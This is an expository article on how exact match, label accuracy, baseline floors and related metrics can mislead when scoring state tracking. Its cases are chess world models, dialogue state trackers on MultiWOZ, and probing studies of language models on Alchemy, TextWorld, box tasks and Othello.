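Exact match and label accuracy are the two ends of a range. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, propose two families of measures that fill it. Written as scores for a state with $j$ of its $K$ labels right, they are:

$$\text{binomial score} = \frac{\binom{j}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{polynomial score} = \left(\frac{j}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

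The binomial score is the share of all groups of $k$ labels in which every label is right. It equals label accuracy at $k=1$ and exact match at $k=K$. A chess position with one wrong label out of 75 scores 98.7% at $k=1$, 86.7% at $k=10$ and 0 at $k=75$. The polynomial score has no such direct interpretation, but its setting $\alpha$ can be any number from 1 upwards. The score equals label accuracy at $\alpha=1$ and approaches exact match as $\alpha$ grows.

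For the three lamps, the preferred guess changes with $k$:

| Guess | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three on | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only the first lamp off | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The best prediction may change abruptly even though the scores change gradually with the setting $k$. In an example with five labels, Hüllermeier and colleagues show that the best prediction at $k=4$ differs from the one at $k=3$ on every label. An intermediate setting is therefore a different target, and its best prediction need not be a compromise between those at the two extremes.

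Both families treat all labels alike, so any ten correct squares earn the same credit, whether or not the squares are related. An older measure, the covering error, instead counts failures on groups of labels chosen in advance. Averaging component exact match over the board, rules and counters of a chess position would follow the same principle.

The best guess can differ even between partial-credit scores. The F-measure, which is common where few labels are present, ignores labels correctly marked absent. It is twice the number of correctly predicted present labels, divided by the number predicted present plus the number actually present. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* that choosing the most likely value of each label can score up to 0.5 below the best guess on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1. If exactly one of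 three lamps is off, each is equally likely to be the one, and "present" means off, then guessing "all on" scores 0 and guessing one possible arrangement averages 1/3. The best guess is "all off", which always scores 1/2 but has the lowest label accuracy of any guess.

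## What can high label accuracy hide?

A model can get most labels right without tracking what happens. Suppose a program always outputs the starting position, whatever moves are played. If White opens by moving a knight from g1 to f3, only four of the 75 labels change: the two squares, the side to move and the lower byte of the halfmove clock. The program still gets 94.7% of the labels right. That is close to the 95.8% that the smallest Transformer tested by Walker and Lyons averages on human games, although the program's score would fall as the game went on.

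A floor is the score that a simple rule reaches without tracking the state. Two rules account for much of the unearned credit in label accuracy. One always gives each label its most common value, and the other repeats the initial state. If $Y_{k,t}$ is the true value of label $k$ after $t$ events, their expected label accuracies are:

$$\text{most common value} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{v} P(Y_{k,t}=v) \qquad\qquad \text{no change} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(Y_{k,t}=Y_{k,0})$$

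A rule that always guesses each label's most common value can have high average label accuracy and still almost never get a whole state right, because every label would need to have its most common value at the same time. The same is true of a rule that guesses each label keeps its old value, which gets the whole state right only when no label has changed.

In chess, repeating the initial state works best in the opening, and calling every square empty works best in the endgame, where a board with four pieces left has 60 empty squares out of 64. A few labels are easy to predict throughout the game. The en passant labels are "none" in most positions, and the upper byte of the fullmove number stays at 0 until move 256.

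### Empty slots in dialogue tracking

Labels that rarely differ from their usual value are especially common in dialogue state tracking. A tracker reads a conversation between a user and a booking service and records what the user has asked for. Its state is a list of slots, such as the area of a hotel or the day of a train journey. Most slots stay empty because one conversation covers only a little of what the service offers.

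*Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (Moghe, Steedman and Birch, 2021) gives an example with 135 slots, five of which should be filled. The tracker fills those five but gets two wrong, and it correctly leaves the other 130 empty. Its slot accuracy, the field's name for label accuracy, is 133 out of 135, or 98.5%. A tracker that left every slot empty would score 96.3%. For this reason, Moghe and colleagues don't report slot accuracy.

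Label accuracy also depends on how many slots the designers include. Without the 130 empty slots, the same answers would score 60% on the five relevant ones. Exact match is zero in both cases, because adding labels the model always gets right never changes it.

The gap between label accuracy and exact match is large on real data. MultiWOZ is a collection of about 10,000 written conversations about subjects such as hotels, trains and restaurants, and researchers usually score it on 30 slots. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, tested four trackers that got between 96.7% and 97.4% of these slots right, but only 49% to 53% of complete states. An error rate of 3% over 30 slots amounts to almost one wrong slot per turn. They also found that predicting nothing at every turn gets about 81% of slots right, which implies that fewer than six slots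 are filled on average.

Such a high floor leaves little room for trackers to differ in slot accuracy. In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) ran ten trackers on MultiWOZ. The trackers' slot accuracies all fell within 1.09 points of each other, while exact match ranged from 47% to 61%.

A tracker that never fills in a slot also scores above zero on exact match, although this is harder to notice. Many conversations begin with a greeting, before the user has asked for anything specific, so the correct state at that point is empty and the tracker gets it right.

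### Beakers that nobody touched

The best-documented case of credit for unchanged labels comes from an early probing study of language models, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. Li, Nye and Andreas tested BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), both tiny by current standards, on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts describe the contents of several beakers, then give instructions written by people for draining, pouring or mixing them. In TextWorld, a player moves through rooms in a text game and handles objects.

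They fine-tuned the language models on each kind of text, froze them, and trained linear probes on their activations. For Alchemy, the probe used the activations at the words that give a beaker's initial contents to predict the colour and amount of its current contents. For TextWorld, it used the activations at mentions of an object or pair of objects to classify propositions about them as true, false or unknown.

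The study reports an entity score and a state score. The entity score is the share of entities with every proposition right, which is component exact match with one beaker or object as the component. The state score is ordinary exact match. The study compares the probes with simple rules and with a probe on a network with random weights.

| Readout or rule | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, states |
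|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Repeat the initial state | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

On Alchemy, the T5 probe beats the no-change rule, which repeats the initial state, by only 13 points in per-beaker accuracy. The state score separates them more clearly because nearly every instruction changes at least one beaker, so the no-change rule nearly always gets at least one wrong.

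Each Alchemy scene has seven beakers, so the independence prediction for T5 is $0.755^7$, or 14.0%, close to the measured 14.3%. This match doesn't show that the errors were independent. BART has nearly the same entity score and a prediction of 13.3%, but it got only 7.6% of states right. In both models, effects that raise exact match may partly cancel effects that lower it. BART's error rate per beaker rises from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four, and this mix of easy and hard states raises exact match. But the probe gets 44.6% of changed beakers wrong, against 13.3% of unchanged ones, and such differences between labels lower exact match.

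The entity score also hid most of the benefit of the extra training. Without that training, the T5 probe got 74.1% of beakers right, only 1.4 points less than with it, but its state score was 4.3% instead of 14.3%.

On TextWorld, the better of the two simple rules depends on the score. Choosing the most frequent state is better for single entities (81.8% against 74.1%), but repeating the initial state is better for whole states (9.7% against 1.8%). The T5 probe is well above both rules on both scores, so the TextWorld results are stronger evidence than the Alchemy results. When the probe read only the last mention of each entity, it improved to 97.6% of entities and 58.6% of states.

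Li, Nye and Andreas called the models' representations "approximate and error-prone" and did not claim that the models held complete states. They stressed that the main probes recovered at best 53.8% of complete states in tasks that most people would find very simple. They still concluded that the models represent meaning in a narrow sense, because the representations have structure, can be read out, and affect the generated text when edited.

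The researchers also warned that they could not tell whether errors came from the probe or the model. When they trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the same activations, it got 53.5% of Alchemy states exactly right, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe. A decoder can work out part of the state itself, but one trained on activations from a randomly initialised network got 0%, so the trained activations must have contained information that the linear probe could not use.

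The appendix gives the average number of wrong beakers as 2.7 out of 7, but also as 25.0%, which would be 1.75 out of 7. The error rates for changed and unchanged beakers support the 25.0% figure.

### Beakers that ended up empty

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, examined which beakers the Alchemy probe got right. Besides the 62.7% that had not changed, another 24.9% had held liquid at the start and were now empty. An instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" can be enough to show that a beaker is empty, whatever it held before. Together, these two groups made up 87.6% of the beakers. The probe was right on 86.8% of the beakers in these groups, but on only 3.1% of the rest, which had changed but were not empty.

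The error analysis by Li, Nye and Andreas fits this finding. When the BART probe was wrong, it gave the beaker's initial contents in 36.8% of cases and "empty" in the other 63.2%. Every wrong answer was therefore one that one of the two simple rules would also have given.

The reanalysis also weakens the evidence from exact match. A seven-beaker state contains on average 0.87 hard beakers, and the probe gets 3.1% of those right, or 0.027 per state. A state with a hard beaker is exactly right only if that beaker is right, so at most 2.7% of all states can both contain one and be fully correct. If the same split holds for the T5 probe, at least 11.6 of the 14.3 percentage points in its exact-match score come from states in which every beaker was either unchanged or newly empty. The floor for whole states was 0.0% because the rule behind it was so simple. A rule that repeated the initial state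 but emptied every drained beaker would get some of these states exactly right.

Kim and Schuster found that the probe results did not conclusively show tracking, and left open whether the models or the test were at fault. They then built a harder test with seven boxes, each holding at most three of 100 possible objects, and up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects between boxes. The test has no operation for emptying a box, so the model can't infer the result from a single word. The model must name exactly the right objects for one box, and they report results for changed and unchanged boxes separately. Of the models they tried without further training, all now old, only GPT-3.5 models tracked changes beyond the simple cases.

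### One box or all seven

A model can also do well on the labels it is asked for and fail on the rest of the state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the box task to test whether the model keeps all seven boxes up to date while reading or collects what it needs when it reaches the query. The prompt describes the boxes, lists the operations, and ends with the words "Box 1 contains the".

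They trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the final word of the prompt, with one probe for each of the 100 objects:

| Probes | Question about each object | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | Which box is it in? | 8 (seven boxes, or none) |
| Queried box | Is it in the box named at the end? | 2 |
| Mention | Does it appear anywhere in the text? | 2 |

Raw accuracy would be almost meaningless for the queried box. The box holds at most three of the 100 objects, so a probe that always answers "absent" is right at least 97% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on objects mentioned in the text. In their example, the text mentions nine objects and three of them end up in the queried box, so always answering "absent" is still right for six of the nine. That share rises in longer texts, which mention more objects while the box still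 holds at most three.

In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on program code, the whole-world probes stayed below 30% on mentioned objects at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing among eight answers. The probes for the queried box reached 89%. The mention probes also did well, so the activations contained information about other objects, but not in a form that let a linear probe reliably assign them to boxes. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger general model, gave a similar result. The researchers concluded that the models do not keep track of the whole world as they read, but gather the relevant information once the query names a box.

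They also checked whether the models update the queried box step by step from layer to layer. If so, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers. They found no such order and concluded that the models combine the relevant operations in parallel.

This is stronger evidence that the model lacks a complete state readable by a linear probe than that it lacks any complete state. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible readout finds, as the Alchemy decoder and the Othello probes show. Still, the gap between 89% and less than 30% shows that a good score on one queried box doesn't guarantee a good score on all seven.

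Even a high score on one box can be misleading. Tang and colleagues trained further probes at the box numbers inside the operations, to see whether the model records a box's contents each time an operation changes them. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes got 88% of mentioned objects right. But they marked as present only 29% of the objects that were in a box (recall), and only 13% of the objects they marked as present were there (precision). They marked about 223 objects as present for every 100 that were.

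The three figures apply only to these probes on operations, not to the whole-world probes or the main probes for the queried box, which had much better recall and precision at almost the same accuracy.

| Where the probe read CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the final query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
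| Last word of the final query | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The probes could reach 88% accuracy because absent objects greatly outnumber present ones. The probes missed 71% of the present objects, and these misses can't exceed the total error of 12%. If the figures cover the same examples, present objects were at most about 17% of the cases, and always answering "absent" would have scored at least 83%, at most about five points below the probes. The many false alarms may come from the training method, which gave more weight to errors on the rarer answer.

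Tang and colleagues inferred from the jump in precision and recall at the last word that the model assembles the contents of the box only after the query has named it. But when CodeLlama-13B had to write out the contents of a non-empty box, it named exactly the right objects in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box.

The study also suggests how a model can often answer correctly without keeping a full state. When an operation removes an object, the models appear to attach a tag that suppresses the object's name in the answer, whichever box the query is about. This usually works, but it should cause certain errors, which the researchers then found in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag corrected some of them.

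### Floors for the Othello probes

The accuracy floor for the Othello-GPT board probes is less obvious. The list of moves already shows where every disc was placed and who placed it, but a network has to work out the "flips", in which trapped discs change colour.

*How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, measures how far one can get without working out any flips. It trains ordinary classifiers on three summaries of the moves, each of which contains the one before it:

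- Position: the move number and the location of the square.
- Recency: also whether one of the last four moves was on this square, who made it, and how far the square is from the last move.
- Placement: also whether anyone has ever played on this square, who did, and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

The study then states a probe's accuracy as a share of the headroom, the distance between the floor and the highest possible score. For Othello the highest possible score is 100%, because the moves determine the board:

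$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{100\% - \text{floor}}$$

The probes and classifiers used the same positions from 1,000 random legal games, with separate games for training and testing. Always choosing the most common value would get 46% of squares right. In the black/white coding, the non-linear probe got 89.2% right and the linear probe 74.5%. In the coding that labels discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move, the two probes got 98.5% and 98.6% right, respectively.

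| Coding | Summary of the moves | Floor | Share of headroom, non-linear probe | Share of headroom, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white | Position | 62% | 72% | 33% |
| Black/white | Recency | 66% | 68% | 24% |
| Black/white | Placement | 80% | 45% | −30% |
| Mine/theirs | Position | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| Mine/theirs | Recency | 66% | 95% | 96% |
| Mine/theirs | Placement | 81% | 92% | 92% |

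Information about who placed each disc is enough to beat the linear black/white probe. The best classifier on the move summaries was non-linear, but a linear one still beat the probe, reaching 76%. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network computes flips. In the mine/theirs coding, a linear probe recovers 92% of what placement leaves unexplained, which is good evidence that the network does compute flips.

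The 45% for the non-linear black/white probe is probably too low. The study trained its probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original Othello-GPT study, and presents its results as lower bounds. The original non-linear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, which would recover about 90% of the headroom above the same placement floor, though the two studies tested on different positions. The original linear probe got 22.2% of squares wrong, which would still put it below the floor.

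The floor also depends on which summaries the researcher allows. According to the study, a summary that guessed at flips would score higher, leaving less of the probes' accuracy to explain. Much of the floor comes from empty squares, which are easy to recognise from the placement summary because no one has played there. On occupied squares alone, the placement summary is 64% accurate in the black/white coding and 65% accurate in the other.

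These floors apply to single squares. The floor for exact match would be much lower, as it was for the beakers, because every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc, so a literal placement board would rarely be correct on every square.

### Repairs and what they miss

The simplest fix is to score only the labels that have changed. This removes the credit for repeating the initial state, but not for other shortcuts. On Alchemy, about two thirds of the changed beakers had become empty, so always answering "empty" would have scored 67%. The BART probe got 55.4% of changed beakers right, which is below that baseline. Of the beakers that had changed and still held something, the probe studied by Kim and Schuster got only 3.1% right.

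Scoring only the changed labels also misses errors where the model changes a label that should have stayed the same. A model could wrongly alter half of the untouched beakers without lowering its score. Keeping a label unchanged is part of tracking, since a rook that has stood on a1 for forty moves must still be there in the predicted position. Reporting changed and unchanged labels separately is therefore better than dropping the unchanged ones.

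*Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) proposes a related fix for dialogue, which is to score a slot only in conversations that involve its subject. Without this restriction, all three trackers in the study scored above 90% on every slot. The restriction removes credit for leaving hotel slots empty in conversations about trains, but a tracker still gets credit for correctly leaving one empty in a conversation about hotels.

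Precision and recall give no credit for correctly leaving things empty or absent. Both are needed because recall doesn't penalize false additions. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user wants an Indian restaurant in the centre for two people. One tracker gets the area right and the food wrong, and adds a request the user never made. Another makes the same predictions and adds two more false requests. Both trackers have a recall of one third.

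Their own proposal, relative slot accuracy, counts only slots that are filled in the true or the predicted state. It gives the two trackers 1/4 and 1/6. In the example with 135 slots, the score falls from 98.5% to 60%. But its definition gives a turn 0 when the true and predicted states are both empty, even though the tracker has made no mistake.

These scores can still give a tracker credit for correct answers from earlier turns. Dey and colleagues show a turn in which the tracker's only new entry doesn't match the reference answer, but the recall-based score is 5 out of 7 because it counts five correct slots from earlier turns.

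Precision and recall also don't show whether the correct parts belong to the same state. When Tang and colleagues tested CodeLlama-13B on boxes with a single added object, it reached 91% precision and 66% recall but named the complete contents only about 19% of the time. It tended to name either the objects from the initial description or the added one, rarely both. Among the ten dialogue trackers, TripPy had the highest exact match (61.3%) but the lowest F-measure (85.7%), so a combined score for precision and recall can't replace exact match.

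Precision and recall are also difficult to apply to a chessboard, where every square has one of 13 values, because a researcher would have to choose which value counts as "absent". The obvious choice is "empty". If a network then correctly puts a knight on f3 but also leaves one on g1, the now-empty square it came from, the extra knight would lower precision for pieces but not recall.

The third repair, accuracy relative to a floor, works for any kind of label and corrects for common values and unchanged labels if the rule that sets the floor includes both. On MultiWOZ, the best of the four trackers got 97.4% of slots right, which is about 86% of the way from the accuracy of predicting nothing to perfect accuracy. The result depends on the rule chosen. On Alchemy, the T5 probe recovers 34% of the gap between the no-change rule and perfect accuracy, but this figure does not show that the same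 kind of probe fails on almost every beaker that requires combining the initial contents with an instruction. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends that researchers choose the floor before they look at the probe scores, and report several floors when no single choice is obvious.

A share of headroom is still an average over labels. The non-linear mine/theirs probe recovers 92% of the headroom above placement, but under the bounds on exact match it could still get as few as 4% of boards entirely right. Researchers can apply the same correction to exact match by counting how often the simple rule gets every label right. For TextWorld, this raises the floor from zero to 9.7% of states, and the T5 probe's exact match of 53.8% becomes 49% of the headroom.

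## How can one wrong component decide an exact-match result?

Exact match depends only on the labels that go wrong, and there may be very few of them. In Walker and Lyons's chess benchmark, four of the 75 labels are enough to move one of the largest networks from second place to last.

### The weakest component sets a ceiling

Just as exact match can't exceed the accuracy of the least accurate label, it can't exceed the component exact match of the weakest component. It can be lower, because errors in different components may fall in different states. If $E_S$ is the component exact match of component $S$, and the components together cover all the labels, then:

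$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_S (1-E_S)\Bigr) \;\le\; E \;\le\; \min_S E_S$$

Exact match reaches the upper bound when every failed state has an error in the weakest component. It reaches the lower bound when no state has errors in more than one component, or when every state has an error.

Walker and Lyons give the breakdown for the largest network of each family on the full-length random games:

| Network | Board | Rules | Board and rules | Counters | Complete state |
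|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 92.08% | 99.26% | 92.01% | 86.99% | 81.13% |
| SLiCE | 84.97% | 98.34% | 84.64% | 84.77% | 73.46% |
| Transformer | 81.25% | 97.53% | 81.10% | 84.85% | 72.93% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.44% | 99.93% | 87.43% | 65.92% | 61.19% |

Gated DeltaNet gets 87.4% of boards and 99.9% of the rule variables right, but only 65.9% of the counters. An exact match requires correct counters, so it could not have scored above 65.9% even if it had got every board right. Its measured exact match is 61.2%, the lowest of the four networks, though it would rank second if the counters were excluded.

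The same figures show how the failures overlap. Subtracting the exact-match score from the score for board and rules gives the share of states in which only the counters are wrong, and similar subtractions give the other shares.

| Network | All right | Only counters wrong | Only board or rules wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 81.1% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| SLiCE | 73.5% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
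| Transformer | 72.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 61.2% | 26.2% | 4.7% | 7.8% |

In about two thirds of Gated DeltaNet's failed states, the board and rule variables are perfect and only the counters are wrong. The same is true of more than half of the failed states of Mamba-3, the best network, so errors in the counters are not limited to one design.

The seven rule labels, by contrast, hardly affect the result. The Transformer gets at least one of them wrong in 2.5% of positions, but it nearly always gets the board wrong there too. Only 0.15% of all positions have a correct board and a wrong rule label. Dropping these labels from the state would raise exact match by at most a third of a percentage point for any of the four networks.

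A component's size therefore matters much less in exact match than in label accuracy. The counters make up 4 of 75 labels, so a network that got all four wrong in every position would lose only 5.3 points of label accuracy. Gated DeltaNet gets at least one counter wrong in 34% of positions in these games, yet its label accuracy is 99.22%, or 0.585 wrong labels per position. The counters account for at least 58% of those wrong labels.

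The accuracy of the weakest component limits exact-match accuracy only when all the scores cover the same states. Kim and colleagues report that the dialogue tracker SOM-DST gets 52.4% of complete states right on MultiWOZ, but only 49.2% of the hotel component. The hotel score must therefore cover a different set of turns, probably one with fewer turns in which no hotel has come up.

### Where in the game the scores part

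Walker and Lyons also break down the scores by the number of single turns played. Each cell below shows exact match, then label accuracy.

| Single turns | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99 / 100.00 | 99.98 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 99.98 / 100.00 |
| 80–100 | 89.75 / 99.85 | 86.50 / 99.79 | 96.01 / 99.94 | 95.07 / 99.93 |
| 160–180 | 79.95 / 99.68 | 80.17 / 99.67 | 88.99 / 99.83 | 86.80 / 99.80 |
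| 240–260 | 72.82 / 99.56 | 82.01 / 99.67 | 88.26 / 99.80 | 13.23 / 98.60 |
| 320–340 | 37.61 / 98.69 | 34.53 / 98.79 | 46.44 / 99.05 | 1.25 / 97.86 |
| 400–420 | 0.04 / 96.04 | 14.34 / 98.06 | 20.74 / 98.44 | 0.00 / 97.29 |
| 500–520 | 0.00 / 93.48 | 0.00 / 96.18 | 0.00 / 97.23 | 0.00 / 96.08 |

Short games drop out of the later rows, so the rows don't all cover the same games. This may be why SLiCE appears to improve slightly between turns 160 and 260.

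Between turns 400 and 420, the Transformer still gets 96.0% of labels right, but with about three wrong labels per position, it gets only 0.04% of positions entirely right. Gated DeltaNet declines much earlier and more suddenly. Between turns 240 and 260, it has about one wrong label per position and an exact match of 13.2%.

One very inaccurate label could explain both the gap between Gated DeltaNet's two scores and nearly all of the drop. About 80 turns earlier, the model had 0.15 wrong labels per position and an exact match of 86.8%. If one label then began to fail in 85% of positions, independently of the others, and nothing else changed, exact match would fall to 13%. Wrong labels would rise by 0.85 per position, close to the measured rise of 0.90.

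The published breakdown treats the two counters as one component and doesn't split it by game length, so we can only infer which label this might be. The fullmove number is more likely. It depends only on how many turns have passed, so it reaches the same value at the same point in every game, which would fit a sudden drop across nearly all games. Between turns 240 and 260 it runs from 121 to 130, and the human games in the test set average only 69 single turns, so the training games probably contain few numbers that high. The output head treats each of the 256 values of a byte as a separate class, and a network has little chance to learn a class it rarely sees. The halfmove clock returns to zero at different points in different games, so its errors should be more scattered. But random play may also produce longer stretches without a capture or pawn move, which would push the clock to values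 that are rare in human games.

In the last row, every network gets almost no positions right. The upper byte of the fullmove number first changes at turn 510, but that can't fully explain the failures because the networks also fail in the ten turns before it.

### What belongs in the state

Gated DeltaNet is either one of the better networks in this comparison or the worst, depending on whether the state includes the counters. Walker and Lyons include the variables beyond the pieces because they affect the legal continuations, the draw counters or the formal description of the position. The side to move, castling rights and en passant labels clearly affect the legal continuations. The halfmove clock matters for a draw rule. The only reason to include the fullmove number is that it is part of the formal description, since a network can get it wrong without misjudging any legal move.

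There is still a case for including the fullmove number, because the benchmark is meant to test whether a network keeps an exact running record, and counting moves is a simple case of that. The number also can't be guessed from the look of the board, as many of the pieces can. But a network could get it right by counting the moves without reading them. It may therefore get the number wrong only because it has trouble counting beyond the range seen in training, whether or not it can follow a game.

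The results on shorter games support this second reading, because the counters change the rank of the largest Gated DeltaNet only when games are long. When the random games are cut to the lengths of human ones, it gets 98.7% of complete positions right, including the counters, and ranks second.

Another reason to leave a label out is that it is redundant. The en passant rank is always 6 when it is White's turn and 3 when it is Black's, so the side to move and the en passant file determine it. A redundant label adds no information about the game but gives the model another chance to fail the exact-match test. The scores for the rules show that this effect is tiny in this benchmark, but it might be larger in a state with many such labels.

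These arguments don't settle what a chess state must contain, and a researcher who chose the labels after seeing the results could make Gated DeltaNet rank second or last. The choice is easier to trust if researchers make it beforehand and state the purpose of each component. If a component is open to dispute, they can also report exact match without it so that readers can judge for themselves, as Walker and Lyons do for the counters.

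The same choice arises in dialogue. In MultiWOZ, the state at each turn holds everything the user has asked for so far. The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, a collection of over 18,000 conversations with virtual assistants, includes only the services under discussion in the current turn, so a wrong hotel entry doesn't make a later turn about trains count as wrong. Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, report that the best tracker in a competition on this dataset got 86.5% of states right. They attribute the unusually high scores partly to this narrower state and partly to a rule that gave credit for nearly correct text values. Exact match therefore measures different things on the two datasets.

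### How one error fails many states

Most labels stay the same from one step to the next, and a tracker that makes a mistake may repeat it at later steps. Suppose a chess game opens with a white knight moving to f3, followed by four moves that leave it there. Including the starting position, the game then has six states of 75 labels each. The table compares three networks whose only mistake is to label the knight as a bishop.

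| Mistake | Label accuracy | Exact match | Trajectory exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move, never corrected | 98.9% | 17% | 0 |
| After the first move, corrected at the next | 99.8% | 83% | 0 |
| After the last move only | 99.8% | 83% | 0 |

The first network misjudged one piece once, but that mistake makes five of its six states wrong. Label accuracy also counts the mistake five times, but the effect is small because there are 74 other labels. Trajectory exact match is zero in every row, whether or not the error lasts.

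An error in a predicted chess position need not persist, because the networks in Chess-World-Model never receive their own predicted positions as input. A later move can also show that a prediction was wrong. For example, if a network predicts a bishop on f3 and the piece there then moves to e5, that piece can't be a bishop.

The two scores together give a rough measure of how much damage is done per failed game. If games have $\bar{T}$ states on average, and $J$ is trajectory exact match, then:

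$$\text{wrong states per failed game} = \frac{\bar{T}\,(1-E)}{1-J}$$

On the random games cut to human length, which average 70 states, the second-largest Gated DeltaNet gets more positions right than the Mamba-3 of the same nominal size (98.06% against 97.52%) but fewer complete games (78.57% against 80.46%). By the formula, Gated DeltaNet has about 6.3 wrong positions per failed game and Mamba-3 about 8.9, so Mamba-3's errors are concentrated in fewer games. These figures don't show whether a failed game contains one lasting error or several brief ones.

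On human games, the second-smallest SLiCE gets 96.6% of positions and 64% of whole games exactly right. If errors were independent across positions, a game of average length would have only about a 9% chance of being perfect. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain games, either because they persist from one position to the next or because some games are much harder than others.

Trajectory exact match can also reverse a ranking. On the full-length random games, Gated DeltaNet is last on per-position exact match but second on trajectory exact match. It gets 5.7% of games entirely right, compared with 10.8% for Mamba-3, 4.9% for the Transformer and 4.4% for SLiCE. This is probably because all four networks make mistakes in very long games, so the perfect games are mostly short ones that end before Gated DeltaNet's sudden drop in accuracy. Its thousands of wrong late positions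 lower per-position exact match, but most of them are in games that would have contained an error anyway.

### The dispute over joint goal accuracy

In dialogue state tracking, where exact match is called joint goal accuracy, the longest argument has been over errors that persist from one turn to the next. In their survey of the field, *Do you follow me?*, Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre (2022) describe joint goal accuracy as the main metric and give the usual complaint that a single wrong value can make every later state in the conversation wrong. It has remained the main metric despite this complaint. *Beyond More Context* (2025) reports it as the primary result because average goal accuracy, the share of filled slots that a tracker gets right, is often saturated.

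Kim and colleagues ran SOM-DST on the 999 test conversations of MultiWOZ and found 642 in which the final state was wrong. In most of these, the first wrong state came near the beginning of the conversation. Only 59 of the 642 had a correct state at any point after the first error, which the researchers attributed to coincidence or differences in annotation. In the other 583, every turn after the first error scored zero, regardless of how well the tracker interpreted the user's later requests.

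This selection makes errors look somewhat more permanent than they are, because the study left out the other 357 conversations, including those in which the tracker made a mistake and then fixed it for good. Still, SOM-DST gets only 36% of final states right, compared with 52.4% of states across all turns, so the average overstates accuracy for a user who cares about the record at the end of the call.

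A conversation described by Dey and colleagues shows how the errors spread. The tracker is again SOM-DST.

| Turn | What the user does | New mismatch with the reference | State exactly right | New entries right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Greets the system | None | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Names a hotel | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Books it for four people and two nights | Hotel's area and star rating missing | No | No |
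| 3 | Asks for an attraction in the centre | None | No | Yes |
| 4 | Accepts a church the system suggests | Name of the church added | No | No |
| 5 | Says goodbye | None | No | Yes |

Exact match is two out of six. The tracker handled turns 3 and 5 correctly, but the omission from turn 2 makes the states at those turns wrong. It is also debatable whether the omission should count as the tracker's error. The user never asked for a particular area or star rating, but the system had mentioned both, and they are in the reference. The system also mentioned the church, which the user accepted, but that is not in the reference.

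Dey and colleagues counted the turns in the whole test set with an exactly correct state and those in which the tracker handled the new information correctly. Of 7,368 turns, SOM-DST got the exact state in 3,912 and handled the new information correctly in 6,084, so 63% of its failed turns contained no new mistake. For the other three trackers in the study, the share was between 45% and 61%.

### Three remedies and the objections to them

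Kim and colleagues proposed relative slot accuracy, which ignores slots that are correctly left empty. It reduces the effect of errors that persist across turns, but an old error still lowers the score of every later turn.

*Granular Change Accuracy* (Aksu and Chen, 2024) illustrates the problem with a six-turn conversation in which the user gives one piece of information in the first turn and another in the last. One tracker gets only the first piece right, and another gets only the second.

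| Score | First right, last wrong | First wrong, last right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 83.3% | 0% |
| Relative slot accuracy | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Flexible goal accuracy | 83.3% | 59.8% |
| Granular change accuracy | 52.4% | 52.4% |

Each tracker made one mistake out of two, but relative slot accuracy separates them by 83 points, the same gap as exact match.

Flexible goal accuracy, proposed by Dey and colleagues, reduces the penalty for old errors as they recede. A turn scores 1 if the state is exactly right and 0 if the turn itself introduces a mistake. If the state is wrong only because of earlier turns, the score depends on the number of turns $x$ since the last new mistake:

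$$\text{score} = 1-e^{-\lambda x}$$

When $\lambda = 0$, this score is exact match, and as $\lambda$ grows, the score approaches the share of turns without a new mistake. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the first turn after a mistake scores 0.39 and the sixth scores 0.95.

This leniency toward earlier errors is hard to justify if the state will be used, because a hotel booked for the wrong day is just as wrong six turns later. The score also rewards turns that add nothing, and a single new error still removes all the credit for its turn. Aksu and Chen found a conversation in which a tracker got only one slot out of four right but scored 48.8%, because it got that slot right at the start and most of the remaining turns added nothing. In a shorter conversation, a tracker with three correct slots out of five scored only 34.8%.

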